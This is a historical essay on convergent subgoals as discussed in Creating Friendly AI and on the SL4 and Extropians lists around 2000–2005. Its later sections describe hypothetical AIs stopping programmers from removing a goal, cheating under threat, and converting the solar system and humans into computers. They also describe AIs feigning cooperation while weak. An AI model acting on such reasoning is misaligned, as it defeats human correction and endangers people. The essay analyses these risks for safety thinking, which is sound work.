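# Convergent subgoals in Creating Friendly AI and on the SL4 mailing list, 2000–2005

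## What were the SL4 mailing list and Creating Friendly AI?

Convergent subgoals are intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, that an artificial intelligence would probably pursue whatever final goal its designers gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the phrase as a heading in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length document on how to build a benevolent AI. In his terminology, a mind values a supergoal for itself, and values a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal. An AI built to cure a disease might want a laboratory, for example, but would have no further use for it once the disease was gone.

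Between 2000 and 2005, Yudkowsky and a small group of other futurists argued about convergent subgoals, mostly on two email lists, SL4 and the older Extropians list. They disagreed about whether a subgoal would stay subordinate to the supergoal it served, and about what an AI would do to the rest of the world in the meantime.

### The two mailing lists

The Extropians were a loose group of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped that science would let people overcome the limits of human biology. Their mailing list was several years old when Yudkowsky began to look for something narrower. In an announcement headed *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians' favourite topics as spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. He also reported that members kept complaining that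 there was too little talk about what to do now, that nobody in the conversation had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor.

The list Yudkowsky announced in April 1999 was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. They used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval they expected to follow. The list was for business proposals, requests for help and project news. Its charter ruled out philosophy, ethics and morality almost entirely, and Yudkowsky referred anyone who wanted to debate them to the Extropians, so a long argument about what goals an AI should have, and what it would do in pursuit of them, was off topic.

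About ten months later, SL4 became a place to discuss that argument. Its first email was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which takes the date from the list's own index. By March members were writing to an address at onelist, the hosting service Yudkowsky had used for the Singularitarians. One member circulated a Washington Post article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies could cause something like human extinction within two generations. Greg A (2000), the chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied on 2 April in the thread *washington post article* that automation could extend humanity's control of the universe, provided people held back its growth enough to keep their essential humanity.

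SL4 stands for "shock level four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of future shock. In *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute invited its readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". It added that they had probably chosen correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. In a reply on the Extropians list headed *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that nearly everyone now used the scale to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By his measure, someone at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy without being shocked.

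Level four covered the most shocking ideas. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, an early member recalls Yudkowsky arguing that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know, and splitting SL4 off from the Extropians so that some people could try. By this account, the biggest subject was artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Members argued over whether such an AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and the early member eventually agreed, though some others never did.

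The same writer lists the well-known names of the time, including the cryptographer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, but is unsure which of them were on the list. Posts confirm that two important figures took part. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind, was exchanging comments with Yudkowsky on SL4 by the end of 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would later state the general thesis of instrumental convergence, also wrote there. In a thread headed *The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) quotes Bostrom telling the other members about a newly finished essay on how evolution could lead to dystopian outcomes.

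SL4 remained connected to the Extropians mailing list. Goertzel sent a post to SL4 on the night of 1 October 2000, and the next day Atkins (2000) copied it into a quarrel on the Extropians list, in a message headed *Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*. The Extropy Institute lent SL4 the server for its first online chat in February 2002. In 2004, SL4's site had a page for its chat room that mentioned "considerable overlap" between the people there and those in the Extropians' room. Several arguments about subgoals started on one list and continued on the other.

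SL4 and the Extropians list differed more in their rules than in their membership. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced that first chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, and said its members preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. He valued the Extropians list for its openness. When its moderators wanted to vet newcomers, he objected in a reply headed *Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure* that the list's main use was as a meeting point for futurists and that barriers to entry would kill it. He thought it needed moderators more willing to use the powers they had.

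### The Singularity Institute and its document

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in July 2000. On 1 January of that year, Yudkowsky had published *The Plan to Singularity*, a first attempt at a complete path to the Singularity. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted it to the Singularitarian, Extropians and transhuman lists. He later added a note saying that the Institute's creation had made much of the plan obsolete.

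*Creating Friendly AI* began as a section of an earlier work, "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky put the unfinished section online in January 2001 without linking to it from the Institute's site. On 18 April he released version 0.9 for open comment among transhumanists, and in May he split the parent work in two, with one half on how to build an AI and the other on how to make it benevolent. Version 1.0, about a fifth longer than the April draft, followed on 15 June. Yudkowsky based its FAQ on questions people had been asking on mailing lists for years. The opening pages include praise from Goertzel and Drexler.

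Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, once the systems are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term describes behaviour without implying a particular mechanism, and he did not mean that programmers should copy the human instincts for friendship. He proposed, as a working model, that an AI should avoid causing anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to prevent such things where it found them, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

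Yudkowsky spent little of the document on that list of good deeds because he thought it was the smaller part of the task. He distinguished three problems, which he called content, acquisition and structure. Content meant getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition meant getting it to learn what Friendliness requires, and structure meant building an AI that wants to learn Friendliness. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but that anyone building a capable AI would have to solve it anyway. Only structure seemed to him unique to Friendly AI. He objected to "endless lists of proscriptions". Programmers would certainly make mistakes, so he wanted a design that could recover from them.

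This preference matters for subgoals because an AI that makes its own plans will find means its programmers never considered, and no list of forbidden acts can cover them all. Those means will be acceptable only if the AI chooses them to serve the right end and judges them by that end.

### Why means mattered so much

A clumsy or destructive plan does limited harm when the planner is weak and supervised, but Yudkowsky asked his readers to assume neither. He used the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross it, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Futurists tended to be cautious like the accountant, assuming slow progress, human help at each stage and a way to shut the AI off. Yudkowsky argued that designers of Friendly AI should be cautious like the engineer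 and prepare for the most powerful and independent AI that might plausibly arrive.

Such an AI would start as a seed AI, one designed to understand and improve its own code, then use the improved version to make further improvements. Yudkowsky assumed that these changes might be rapid, that the AI would direct them itself, and that it might go from the takeoff point to superintelligence, a level of ability far beyond that of humans, in weeks or even hours. He called this a hard takeoff. By the end, the AI would have its own advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and would no longer need human cooperation to succeed or survive. The first version to pass the human level would therefore have to get there without any irreparable errors.

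He also argued that designers should assume they cannot restrain an AI against its will, and that they should not rely on keeping it ignorant, misinformed or stupid. He thought such tricks might work for a while but would fail completely as the AI grew. That left only the AI's own goal system to govern its choice of means.

Yudkowsky had two independent reasons for planning around this case. The first was that the stakes were higher. An AI in charge of traffic is responsible for a few million lives and a superintelligence for billions, so by simple arithmetic a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence deserves as much weight as the certainty of a traffic AI. He did not fully accept the arithmetic, but he thought the point behind it was sound. The second was that he believed a single seed AI with a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome as well as the most dangerous one. *Creating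 Friendly AI* contains little argument for this forecast, and Yudkowsky sent readers to its companion volume, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for that argument.

Goertzel did not share the forecast. In a message to the Extropians headed *\`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel pictured a Friendly AI whose intelligence would rise slowly while it kept working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change Goertzel's mind about the speed. Failing that, he would settle for agreement that it made sense to overdesign for the fast case. This is the toll-bridge argument again, and it does not depend on who was right about the takeoff.

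Creating Friendly AI discusses an example that a sceptic may raise, in which an AI sets out to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the prime numbers, and converts the entire Solar System into computing hardware, wiping out humanity along the way. Nobody asked for the hardware, which is only a subgoal, a means to a proof. Yudkowsky brought up the story to resist the conclusion that people usually drew from it. He argued that it is alarming because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell at once that the AI has behaved in an unfriendly way. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement, they might not have to compromise on the design. It was far from certain that they could, and most of the document tries to show how.

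Yudkowsky was much less worried about an AI gathering power in itself. Some people had insisted that no truly Friendly AI would ever acquire far more power than those around it, but he thought they were confusing physical power with the social power of a dictator. Human beings have an evolved tendency to abuse power, which is why human ethics includes rules against accumulating it, and an AI without that tendency might not need those rules. He hoped the first superintelligence would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through the Singularity. It might even become what he called a Sysop, a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, which would make it impossible to harm anyone without their consent. An AI becoming a Sysop and the AI in the sceptic's story would both take control of a great deal of matter. In Yudkowsky's view they differed in their supergoals, so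 much depended on whether a supergoal could keep control of the means used to pursue it.

### What survives

Most of this argument took place in email, and the surviving record is uneven. The public archive of the Extropians list is missing its earliest posts. In an exchange titled *Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) learned from another member, Harvey Newstrom, that the list had once been open only to paying subscribers, who were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. He was appalled at the thought of losing five years of conversation. The gap falls before 2000, so it doesn't affect the record of the main debate, but it makes it risky to say who first had an idea.

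Posts from both lists survive for the years this report covers, with their authors, dates and times. Members usually quoted the message they were answering, so readers can often check part of one post against another. The SL4 archive runs to at least February 2009, when Riikonen (2009) posted a news story titled *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*.

The surviving copies contain errors. Software generated the surviving SL4 pages in July 2013, and somebody had altered the links by then. In a May 2002 post headed *supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) appears to sign off with a web address that the Institute adopted only years later, whereas his Extropians post from February of that year still has the original one. One copy of the 1999 Singularitarian announcement has lost the new list's name and parts of several sentences, but a second copy preserves some of the missing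 text. The damage affects addresses and a few lines, and the arguments remain readable. The dates in the message headers are more reliable than people's memories.

The most widely available copy of *Creating Friendly AI* is also a later one, typeset again under MIRI's name, with at least one reference that an editor checked in November 2012. Its version history ends at 15 June 2001 and lists no later change to the text. Critics who wrote on the mailing lists in April or May 2001 had only a draft, in which the material on cleanly causal goal systems was still scattered across other sections. In this design, subgoals are nothing more than beliefs about what leads to the supergoals. Yudkowsky first gave the design its own section on 10 June, in a version he never uploaded, and the next version is dated 12 June.

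## How does a goal system generate subgoals?

The first example of a goal in *Creating Friendly AI* is a thermostat. It turns on the air conditioning when a room reaches 74 degrees and the heating when the room falls to 72, steering the room towards 73. Yudkowsky called this goal-oriented behaviour. A mind also has goal-oriented cognition, which a thermostat lacks. The mind represents the world as it is and the world it wants, predicts the result of each available action, and picks the action that leads to the wanted state.

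Such a mind's actions depend on its beliefs as much as on its desires. A mind that wants a wet sponge and knows that water makes sponges wet will put the sponge in water. If it believed that fire made sponges wet, it would burn the sponge. A mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns sponges will also put the sponge in water, and an onlooker could not tell it from one that wanted the sponge wet.

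In what Yudkowsky called a causal goal system, subgoals come from predictions. If A is desirable and the mind predicts that B will lead to A, B inherits desirability from A. B keeps it only while A remains desirable and the prediction stands. For example, a commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that brings in money. Driving to work is the parent goal of getting into the car and the child goal of doing the job. If the commuter loses the car keys, they may take the train, and opening the car door is then no longer desirable.

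### Working the numbers

Yudkowsky gave a numerical example. A mind choosing between A and not-A rates them at 23.75 and 8.94, so it chooses A, which is better by 14.81. Events that would bring about A get their desirability from this difference, not from the full 23.75. If an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, all else being equal, E becomes a child goal of A with a desirability of 83 per cent of 14.81, or 12.29.

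The value of A depends partly on a further goal, B. If the mind later lowers B's value to 10, A's value falls to 19, its lead over not-A shrinks to 10.06, and E's value drops to 8.35, even though E is as likely to lead to A as before. If A's value had fallen below 8.94, the value of not-A, E's value would have been negative and the mind would have had a reason to prevent E.

A longer calculation gives the same value that E inherits from the difference between A and not-A. The calculation assumes that A will not happen without E. With E, the mind gets A 83 per cent of the time and not-A the other 17 per cent, for an average value of 21.23. Without E, it gets not-A, worth 8.94. The difference is again 12.29.

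Yudkowsky did not think that intelligence required this much precision. People make do with rough feelings about how likely or attractive something is, and he expected that tracking desirability to nineteen decimal places would not make an AI more intelligent.

### A formula with no subgoals in it

The commuter's chain of errands makes it look as though no planner could do without subgoals. In principle one could. Yudkowsky described the mathematics in words, and it goes into symbols easily. Let w be a possible state of the world, dᵢ the weight that the mind gives to supergoal i, and fᵢ(w) the degree to which w fulfils that supergoal. The desirability of the state is then

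D(w) = Σᵢ dᵢ · fᵢ(w)

and the desirability of an action a is the average of D over all the states that might result, each weighted by its probability given the action:

D(a) = ∫ P(w | a) · D(w) dw

The mind takes the action with the highest D(a). States the mind wants to avoid can have negative weights. When the possible outcomes form a short list, the integral becomes a sum.

Yudkowsky later worked through a case of this kind in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which uses those terms for what he had earlier called supergoals and subgoals. A man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival is worth 1 and her death 0. She has a 90 per cent chance of living if he gives her penicillin and a 30 per cent chance if he does not, so the two actions have expected values of 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the penicillin. The calculation assigns no separate value to her having received penicillin.

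Neither line of the formula contains subgoals, because the formula connects every action directly to the supergoals. Real planners need subgoals because there are too many actions to score. If an "action" is a whole sequence of steps, the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the formula requires a separate forecast for each. A planner that already knows that shooting itself in the foot is a bad idea can discard every sequence that starts that way.

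Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. It relied on brute force, but even a billion moves a second would not have let it follow every position through to a win or a loss, so it counted pieces and looked for strong positions. Pieces have no value in chess apart from winning, and the count was an easily computed substitute for a forecast that the machine could not compute. Yudkowsky described subgoals in general as cached states between decisions and supergoals, meaning results that a mind stores to avoid working them out again.

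Yudkowsky had been thinking along these lines since at least February 1999, when Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, quoted a message in which Yudkowsky called the goals in his own AI design a messy and rigid way of "caching" decisions. In October 2000 another member of the list, whose name is missing from the surviving copy, expressed a similar idea. They wrote that it did not matter whether AIs used subgoals at all, and that ideally an AI would behave just as if it had considered every possible action and chosen the one that best served its top-level goal.

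Stored results go out of date, however. As the world changes, a subgoal may stop serving its parent goal, start serving a different one or serve two at once. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could devise its plans with quick local rules of thumb and then, before acting, check the finished plan all the way up to the supergoal. Checking one finished plan takes much less computation than checking every alternative, and he thought fast hardware would make the amount trivial. Some errors might still get through, leaving the AI pursuing a subgoal whose parent goal no longer applied. He was willing to treat these as ordinary mistakes, which would become less serious as the AI grew more competent, provided that the AI itself saw them as malfunctions.

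For this reason he wanted the AI to treat the formula as the standard and its own messier workings as an approximation to it. He did not expect any working mind to run the formula as written, because he had stated as a rule in the companion volume that any form of thinking that can be fully formalised is too simple to add much to intelligence.

### Where the chain has to stop

The formula takes the weights on the supergoals as given, but some of the Extropians doubted that there was anything to assign those weights to. The argument began in June 2001 in a thread called *ethics is knowable*. Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who showed that X was a means to Y and then announced that everyone had to do X. He said they had proved nothing unless Y was desirable.

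Max More, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute, replied that he would use "supergoal" for any higher-level goal and was not convinced there were any supergoals in Yudkowsky's sense. Yudkowsky asked where the links between parent and child goals would then end. If a mind wants every state only for the sake of another, no state has any value to pass on.

The cryptographer Hal Finney objected in more detail. He wrote that AI researchers already used "supergoal" to mean roughly what Yudkowsky called a parent goal, and that a private definition would cause confusion. He also asked why some goals should acquire "inherent" desirability once a creature evolves a mind, since plants and bacteria have goals too. Finally, he argued that people are often wrong about their own motives. For example, a man may believe he values something for itself when he is pursuing it to attract a mate.

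Yudkowsky answered that the older usage had combined two meanings. "Parent goal" describes a relation between two goals, while "supergoal" is a kind of goal, so it makes sense to ask what a system's supergoals are but not what its parent goals are. Bacteria are like the thermostat and have no goals in the relevant sense. Evolution's "goals" are not represented in human minds either. People use condoms because they want sex, not reproduction. He offered to drop the word "inherent" if it made Finney think of objective morality.

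Finney had a good point about human motives, and Yudkowsky conceded much of it in *Creating Friendly AI*. A person's supergoals might be their stated philosophy, their emotions, or pain and pleasure, depending on how one looks at it, and Yudkowsky saw no single level at which to find them. The distinction between supergoals and subgoals is easier to defend as a specification for a machine, because programmers can decide which of its values derive from others, though it will describe the finished machine only if they manage to build what they specified.

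### Why value does not always pass down the chain

If C usually leads to B, and B usually leads to A, then C usually leads to A. There are exceptions because A, B and C are descriptions that each cover many different events. Suppose nine in ten instances of B lead to A. The instances of B that C produces may all fall in the remaining tenth, in which case C never leads to A. Yudkowsky pointed out that desirability fails to pass down the chain in exactly these cases. C should then get no value from B, even though B deserves the value it gets from A.

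*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man who wants chocolate from the supermarket, so he wants to drive there, so he wants to get into his car. He could get in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel, but he doesn't consider it, because being in the car normally leads to chocolate only if the car still works. A planner that relied on the stored value of "get into the car" would miss this, so a planner must be ready to discard the stored value and work out the consequences afresh.

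Yudkowsky proposed reading "desirability" as "leads-to-supergoal-ness", so that a cleanly causal goal system contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. An AI with Friendliness as its only supergoal would not have to suppress a rival desire whenever an unfriendly act looked useful for something else, because an act that did not lead to Friendliness would have no desirability.

### Self-improvement as a means to Friendliness

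Yudkowsky told the Extropians in September 2000 that programmers can choose an advanced AI's supergoals, but that they cannot choose its subgoals once it passes a certain level of intelligence. He said some subgoals are still easy to predict, and his main example was self-improvement.

*Creating Friendly AI* derives self-improvement as a subgoal of Friendliness, so no programmer has to install a desire to improve. Self-improvement should produce a more effective AI in the future. If that future AI is Friendly, it will do more good than the present one could. The present AI values Friendliness, so it values the future Friendly AI and therefore values improving itself.

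Yudkowsky saw no valid reason for programmers ever to make one of their own subgoals a supergoal in the AI. He imagined programmers who want a young AI to concentrate on long-term self-improvement instead of on small kindnesses to the people around it. They might be tempted to make self-improvement a separate supergoal and give it more weight than Friendliness. He thought this was a mistake, and told them to ask themselves why they wanted the AI to improve. Their reason was that a more powerful Friendly AI would benefit humanity, and the AI could have the same reason. He thought the values in its goal system should derive from one another in the same way as the values in its programmers' minds.

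The shortcut is dangerous because it removes a condition. In the original chain, self-improvement is valuable only if the improved AI will be Friendly. An AI that valued self-improvement for its own sake would go on wanting to improve even if the result were useless or harmful to everyone else.

Yudkowsky also thought the shortcut was unnecessary, since the derived version could divide the AI's effort the same way. In his diagram of such an AI, most of the desirability flows from future Friendliness, so the AI spends most of its time improving itself or, if it is a commercial product, doing jobs for its users. A smaller amount flows from present Friendliness, which gives the AI practice and teaches it what Friendliness involves.

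Curiosity arises as a subgoal in much the same way. When a list member called Emlyn asked how, Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs curiosity to think, learn and discover, needs those to become better at manipulating reality, and by manipulating reality better can be Friendly more efficiently. Eugene Leitl, a sharp critic on the Extropians list, objected that the same skill would make an AI better at the exact opposite. "A totally impotent devil is not much of a devil," Leitl wrote. He was right. Every step before the last would also hold for a malevolent AI, which is why the same subgoals can arise under very different supergoals. Yudkowsky had shown that a Friendly AI has a reason to be curious, but an AI could be curious without being Friendly.

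### Would a derived goal be strong enough?

A young AI might not see for itself why curiosity is useful. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers tell it, and that the AI treat what they said as evidence. Suppose it starts out thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects a nine in ten chance that the programmers will say curiosity does so if this is true, and a one in ten thousand chance that they will say it if it is false. When they do say it, the AI's confidence rises to 99.9 per cent. Yudkowsky admitted that he made up the figures, but they show that the increase depends mainly on how rarely the programmers make such a claim when it is false. The programmers would therefore have to be honest with the AI. If one in five of the claims they called 99 per cent certain turned out to be false, it would learn to read "99%" as "80%".

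A further worry was that a curious AI would give up exploring if its first few attempts failed, whereas a creature with an independent drive to explore would continue. Yudkowsky replied that the AI only needs to know in advance that curiosity seldom succeeds. Suppose the programmers tell it, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity succeeds about once in a thousand tries but that each success is very valuable. After 1,694 failures in a row, the AI would still be 90 per cent confident in this claim. Its confidence would fall to 10 per cent only after 6,086 failures.

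Some human rules of thumb have the same structure. A traveller who always leaves for the airport thirty minutes early, even with no sign of a delay, wastes half an hour on most trips. The habit is a subgoal, justified by the rare trip on which it saves the price of a ticket. It looks like a value in its own right because the traveller doesn't reconsider it each time.

### Lightning and thunder

Yudkowsky contrasted the causal design with an associative goal system, in which value spreads between things that resemble each other or occur together, and stays there whether or not it proves useful. To compare the two, he imagined a simple AI in a room with a camera, a microphone and a monitor it can control. Its goal is a loud noise. One stormy night it notices that flashes often come shortly before loud noises, and brighter flashes before louder ones. It knows nothing about lightning, but it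 knows it can make a flash with the monitor.

A causal AI would hypothesize that flashes cause noise. In the example, it is 80 per cent confident of this, and it expects a flash to cause noise 95 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true. If the noise is worth 100, flashing the monitor is worth 76. After allowing for a disutility of 1 and the small chance that real lightning will strike anyway, the AI calculates that flashing is worth 74.24 more than doing nothing. It flashes the monitor but hears nothing.

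The silence is evidence against the hypothesis and lowers its probability from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent. Flashing still has an advantage of 14.68, so the AI tries again. After another silence, the probability is about 1 per cent and the advantage is −0.07, so the AI stops. It gives up without anything like pain or frustration, because the hypothesis that made flashing desirable is now very unlikely.

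During the storm, an associative AI would have acquired what Yudkowsky called a "fondness" for flashes. It would keep flashing its monitor despite the silence.

On this basis he challenged other designers, claiming that a cleanly Friendly goal system could match any feature of an associative one, and that a well-designed AI using it would never run more than 1 per cent slower. He offered no proof and had built neither system. His example also gives the associative AI two faults, since it values things merely because they occur together and it never learns from failure. A designer could fix the second fault by letting the fondness fade after repeated silences, and still keep the associations.

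In March 2002, Ben Goertzel described on SL4 a real system he was designing, Novamente, which had no built-in hierarchy of goals. According to *Novamente goal system*, its programmers could get much the same effect by constantly feeding activation to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to link other goals to it. Friendliness would then dominate because of how the programmers had set the parameters, whereas in Yudkowsky's design no other goal could have any value without Friendliness.

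Goertzel thought the strict hierarchy was a weakness. In his theory, a mind is a "dual network", in which a hierarchy of control overlaps with a web of associations. He argued in an essay the same year that an artificial ordering of values with Friendliness at the top would violate that structure and be very unlikely to survive a series of drastic self-modifications. He added that all such ideas, including his own, were highly speculative because nobody yet had an artificial general intelligence to test them on.

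## Which subgoals did Creating Friendly AI expect almost any AI to share?

An AI can have reasons for self-improvement and curiosity without anyone installing them. A malevolent AI would have those reasons too, as Leitl's remark about the devil implied. In section 5.2.7.1 of *Creating Friendly AI*, about two pages titled "Convergent Subgoals", Yudkowsky wrote that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and will turn up in an AI even if nobody designs them in. Bensinger (2015) recounts in *From the MIRI Blog* that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom later argued for a more general version of the idea.

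The section is part of a longer discussion of "emergence", meaning whatever arises in a system without deliberate design. Yudkowsky admitted he was prejudiced against the word. Science fiction writers had used it to claim that complexity alone could produce self-awareness, and people who worried about AI had used it to predict failures without explaining their causes. Nobody could disprove such predictions, and they gave a designer nothing to fix. If evolution already explained a human behavior, he wanted anyone who expected the same behavior from an AI to describe a specific way it could arise. Convergence is one such way, because it requires only an AI that plans.

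### A stranger from Aldebaran

Yudkowsky thought the most obvious convergent subgoal was acquiring personal effectiveness, or the ability to get things done, but he considered this a special case of something broader.

Suppose an AI wants the world to be in a certain state. It will expect to get more of what it wants if a capable mind is working towards that state than if nobody is, and more still if that mind is very capable. So the AI has a reason to want the future to contain an effective entity that shares its goals.

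The entity in this reasoning does not have to be the AI itself. Yudkowsky imagined one with the same goal system arriving from the star Aldebaran, and wrote that it would be "just as good" from the AI's point of view.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI would judge any such entity by its effectiveness and the validity of its goals. A generic goal system, meaning one considered apart from any feature special to Friendliness, would measure validity by similarity to its own goals. The AI would aim for an entity to exist that scored as high as possible on both measures. Its own goals already match exactly, so surviving is a simple way to ensure that the entity has the right goals, and increasing its own abilities is a simple way to make that entity more effective. Yudkowsky therefore called survival and personal effectiveness "sub-subgoals".

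If the stranger from Aldebaran turned out to be twice as capable, the AI would have a reason to hand over its hardware to it. Yudkowsky used much the same logic to answer people who thought a society of selfish, competing AIs would outperform a society of Friendly ones. They argued that competition directs resources to whoever uses them best. He replied that AIs with a shared goal could give the resources to the most effective thinkers among them. They could even trade and imitate selfishness if that produced better results, whereas selfish AIs could use only arrangements that suited each one individually.

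The Aldebaran argument depends on how the goal is written. Two people who each want to be rich have the same goal in a sense, but neither will be satisfied if the other gets the money. Yudkowsky attributed this to the variable "I" in human goals, which each person replaces with their own name. An AI with a goal of that form would not be satisfied by its twin's success. He believed that only evolution, or a reckless programmer, would give a mind such goals, so he expected an ordinary AI to value its survival only as a means to its goals.

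### Subgoals to work with

Yudkowsky divided his examples into convergent subgoals "to work with" and those "to avoid". The first group contained self-enhancement, curiosity, and functional equivalents of human aesthetic perception.

Self-enhancement follows from the Aldebaran argument. Curiosity also helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky thought an AI that was curious only when it expected to find a particular answer would be crippled. The AI does not have to justify each act of exploration separately, because a general belief that exploring pays off is enough. To a human observer, this might look like exploration for its own sake. After a few successes, the AI could form its own theories about which kinds of exploration pay off.

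Yudkowsky said much less about aesthetic perception. People often asked him whether a Friendly AI would be too "utilitarian" to understand curiosity or the appreciation of beauty. He answered that the questioners themselves considered these things so useful that an AI would fail without them, which made them fairly obvious subgoals. This is a weak argument for convergence. It may show that an AI would want whatever benefits a sense of beauty brings to a human thinker, but he did not say what those benefits were or why minds with very different goals would all get them in a similar way.

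### Keeping the goals it started with

The examples to avoid were preserving the current supergoals and converting human bodies into computing material.

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to defend them. Yudkowsky described an AI with three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers want to remove G3. If the AI lets them, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2. The AI judges that outcome by its current goals, which still include G3, so it stops the programmers to ensure that its future self pursues all three.

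Even an AI that is certain of its goals might change them under threat. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considered an AI whose supergoal is growth and whose programmers threaten to destroy it unless it changes its goals. Complying might be rational, presumably because a destroyed AI cannot grow. He added that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to avoid the subgoal of guarding an AI's original supergoals against all change, because he hoped that the AI's understanding of Friendliness would improve. His ideal AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, but an AI that guarded its original supergoals would preserve the misunderstanding. He proposed that a Friendly AI should instead treat its current supergoals as an approximation that might be wrong, and be able to recognise a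 goal system better than its own.

### Why take the solar system apart?

Computronium is matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. To show what might be possible, Yudkowsky cited a design for a one-kilogram computer made of moving rods, each a few thousand atoms in size. It would perform 10²¹ operations a second, about ten thousand times his upper estimate for a human brain. Seventy kilograms of these computers, roughly the weight of a person, would match 700,000 brains. He thought the design was probably too primitive to count as computronium.

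Yudkowsky's argument that many AIs would want to convert the solar system has two premises. The first is that the AI has a supergoal it can fulfil to a higher degree with massive computing power or massive physical machinery. The second is that it has no goal that "notices the current configuration" of the matter it would use. If both are true, he wrote, total conversion is desirable even if the extra fulfilment is extremely minor.

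To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that an AI has one supergoal, worth 100, and a 99.9999 per cent chance of achieving it with the machines it already has. Turning the planets into computers would raise the chance to 99.99999 per cent, a gain of 100 × 0.0000009, or 0.00009. No human would give up a solar system for that, but this AI assigns no value to the solar system as it stands. It therefore has no loss to subtract from the gain, and converting the planets has the higher expected value.

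Human bodies are relevant to the argument only because they are made of matter the AI could use. They make up a minute fraction of the solar system, so the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing them, but it would have no reason to accept even that loss. It could exterminate humanity without hating anyone, and Yudkowsky guaranteed that it would not make speeches about how humans had had their time, since only AIs in films do that.

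The result changes if the AI cares about people. About six billion people were alive in 2001, and an AI that gave any serious weight to their lives would weigh an enormous loss of life against the gain from dismantling the planet. It would need no special rule against dismantling planets, provided that it foresaw what would happen to the people on them.

Conversion might also have drawbacks for an AI that cares about nobody. If the AI has a single supergoal, the only drawbacks that matter to it are those that make the supergoal less likely to be achieved. One is the risk that people will fight back, which could easily outweigh a gain of 0.00009 while the AI is weak.

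### Getting along with rough equals

In section 4.2.3, Yudkowsky considered whether people could make AIs friendly simply by treating them well, and argued that a weak AI has a reason to cooperate with people whatever its supergoals are. As long as others have something an AI wants, or can hurt it, the AI has a rational subgoal of not annoying them. He thought this applied equally to a selfish AI, a Friendly AI, and an AI bent on exterminating humanity or baking a 200-foot cheesecake. Each of them, if intelligent enough, would discover or invent reciprocal alliance, in which each side helps the other because it expects help in return.

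Yudkowsky called this effect a convergent subgoal that would emerge in any mind, Friendly or not. But it would last only while AIs remained close to human intelligence, took part in human society and commerce, and lacked the physical means to try to wipe out humanity. That period would be very short if a takeoff lasted only hours or weeks, as he thought likely. He quoted Michael M. Butler, who pointed out that even Robert Axelrod's early book *The Evolution of Cooperation* treated rough parity between the players as essential.

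Human friendship is different because true friends stay loyal even when the friendship is no longer useful to them. Yudkowsky thought evolution had favoured this loyalty for two reasons. In an uncertain world, people who dropped friends too readily would lose some who might have been useful later. People also prefer allies who will not desert them, and are fairly good at recognising them. He thought programmers would have to build lasting loyalty into an AI, because he did not expect it to arise as a convergent subgoal. In his view, only an alliance based on such loyalty would protect anyone once the AI had become a superintelligence.

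He saw no advantage in making an AI's loyalty depend on kind treatment. He could not see why "be Friendly for ever if people are kind to you while you are weak" would be easier to build than "be Friendly", and he thought it would carry extra risks. An AI that was only an ally might "pension us off", keeping most of the galaxy and giving humanity one per cent as thanks for being its parents. He considered that a decent outcome, but less than people could have had.

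If an AI bent on extermination would cooperate while it was weak, then years of good behaviour by a weak AI are poor evidence that it is Friendly.

### Where convergence fails

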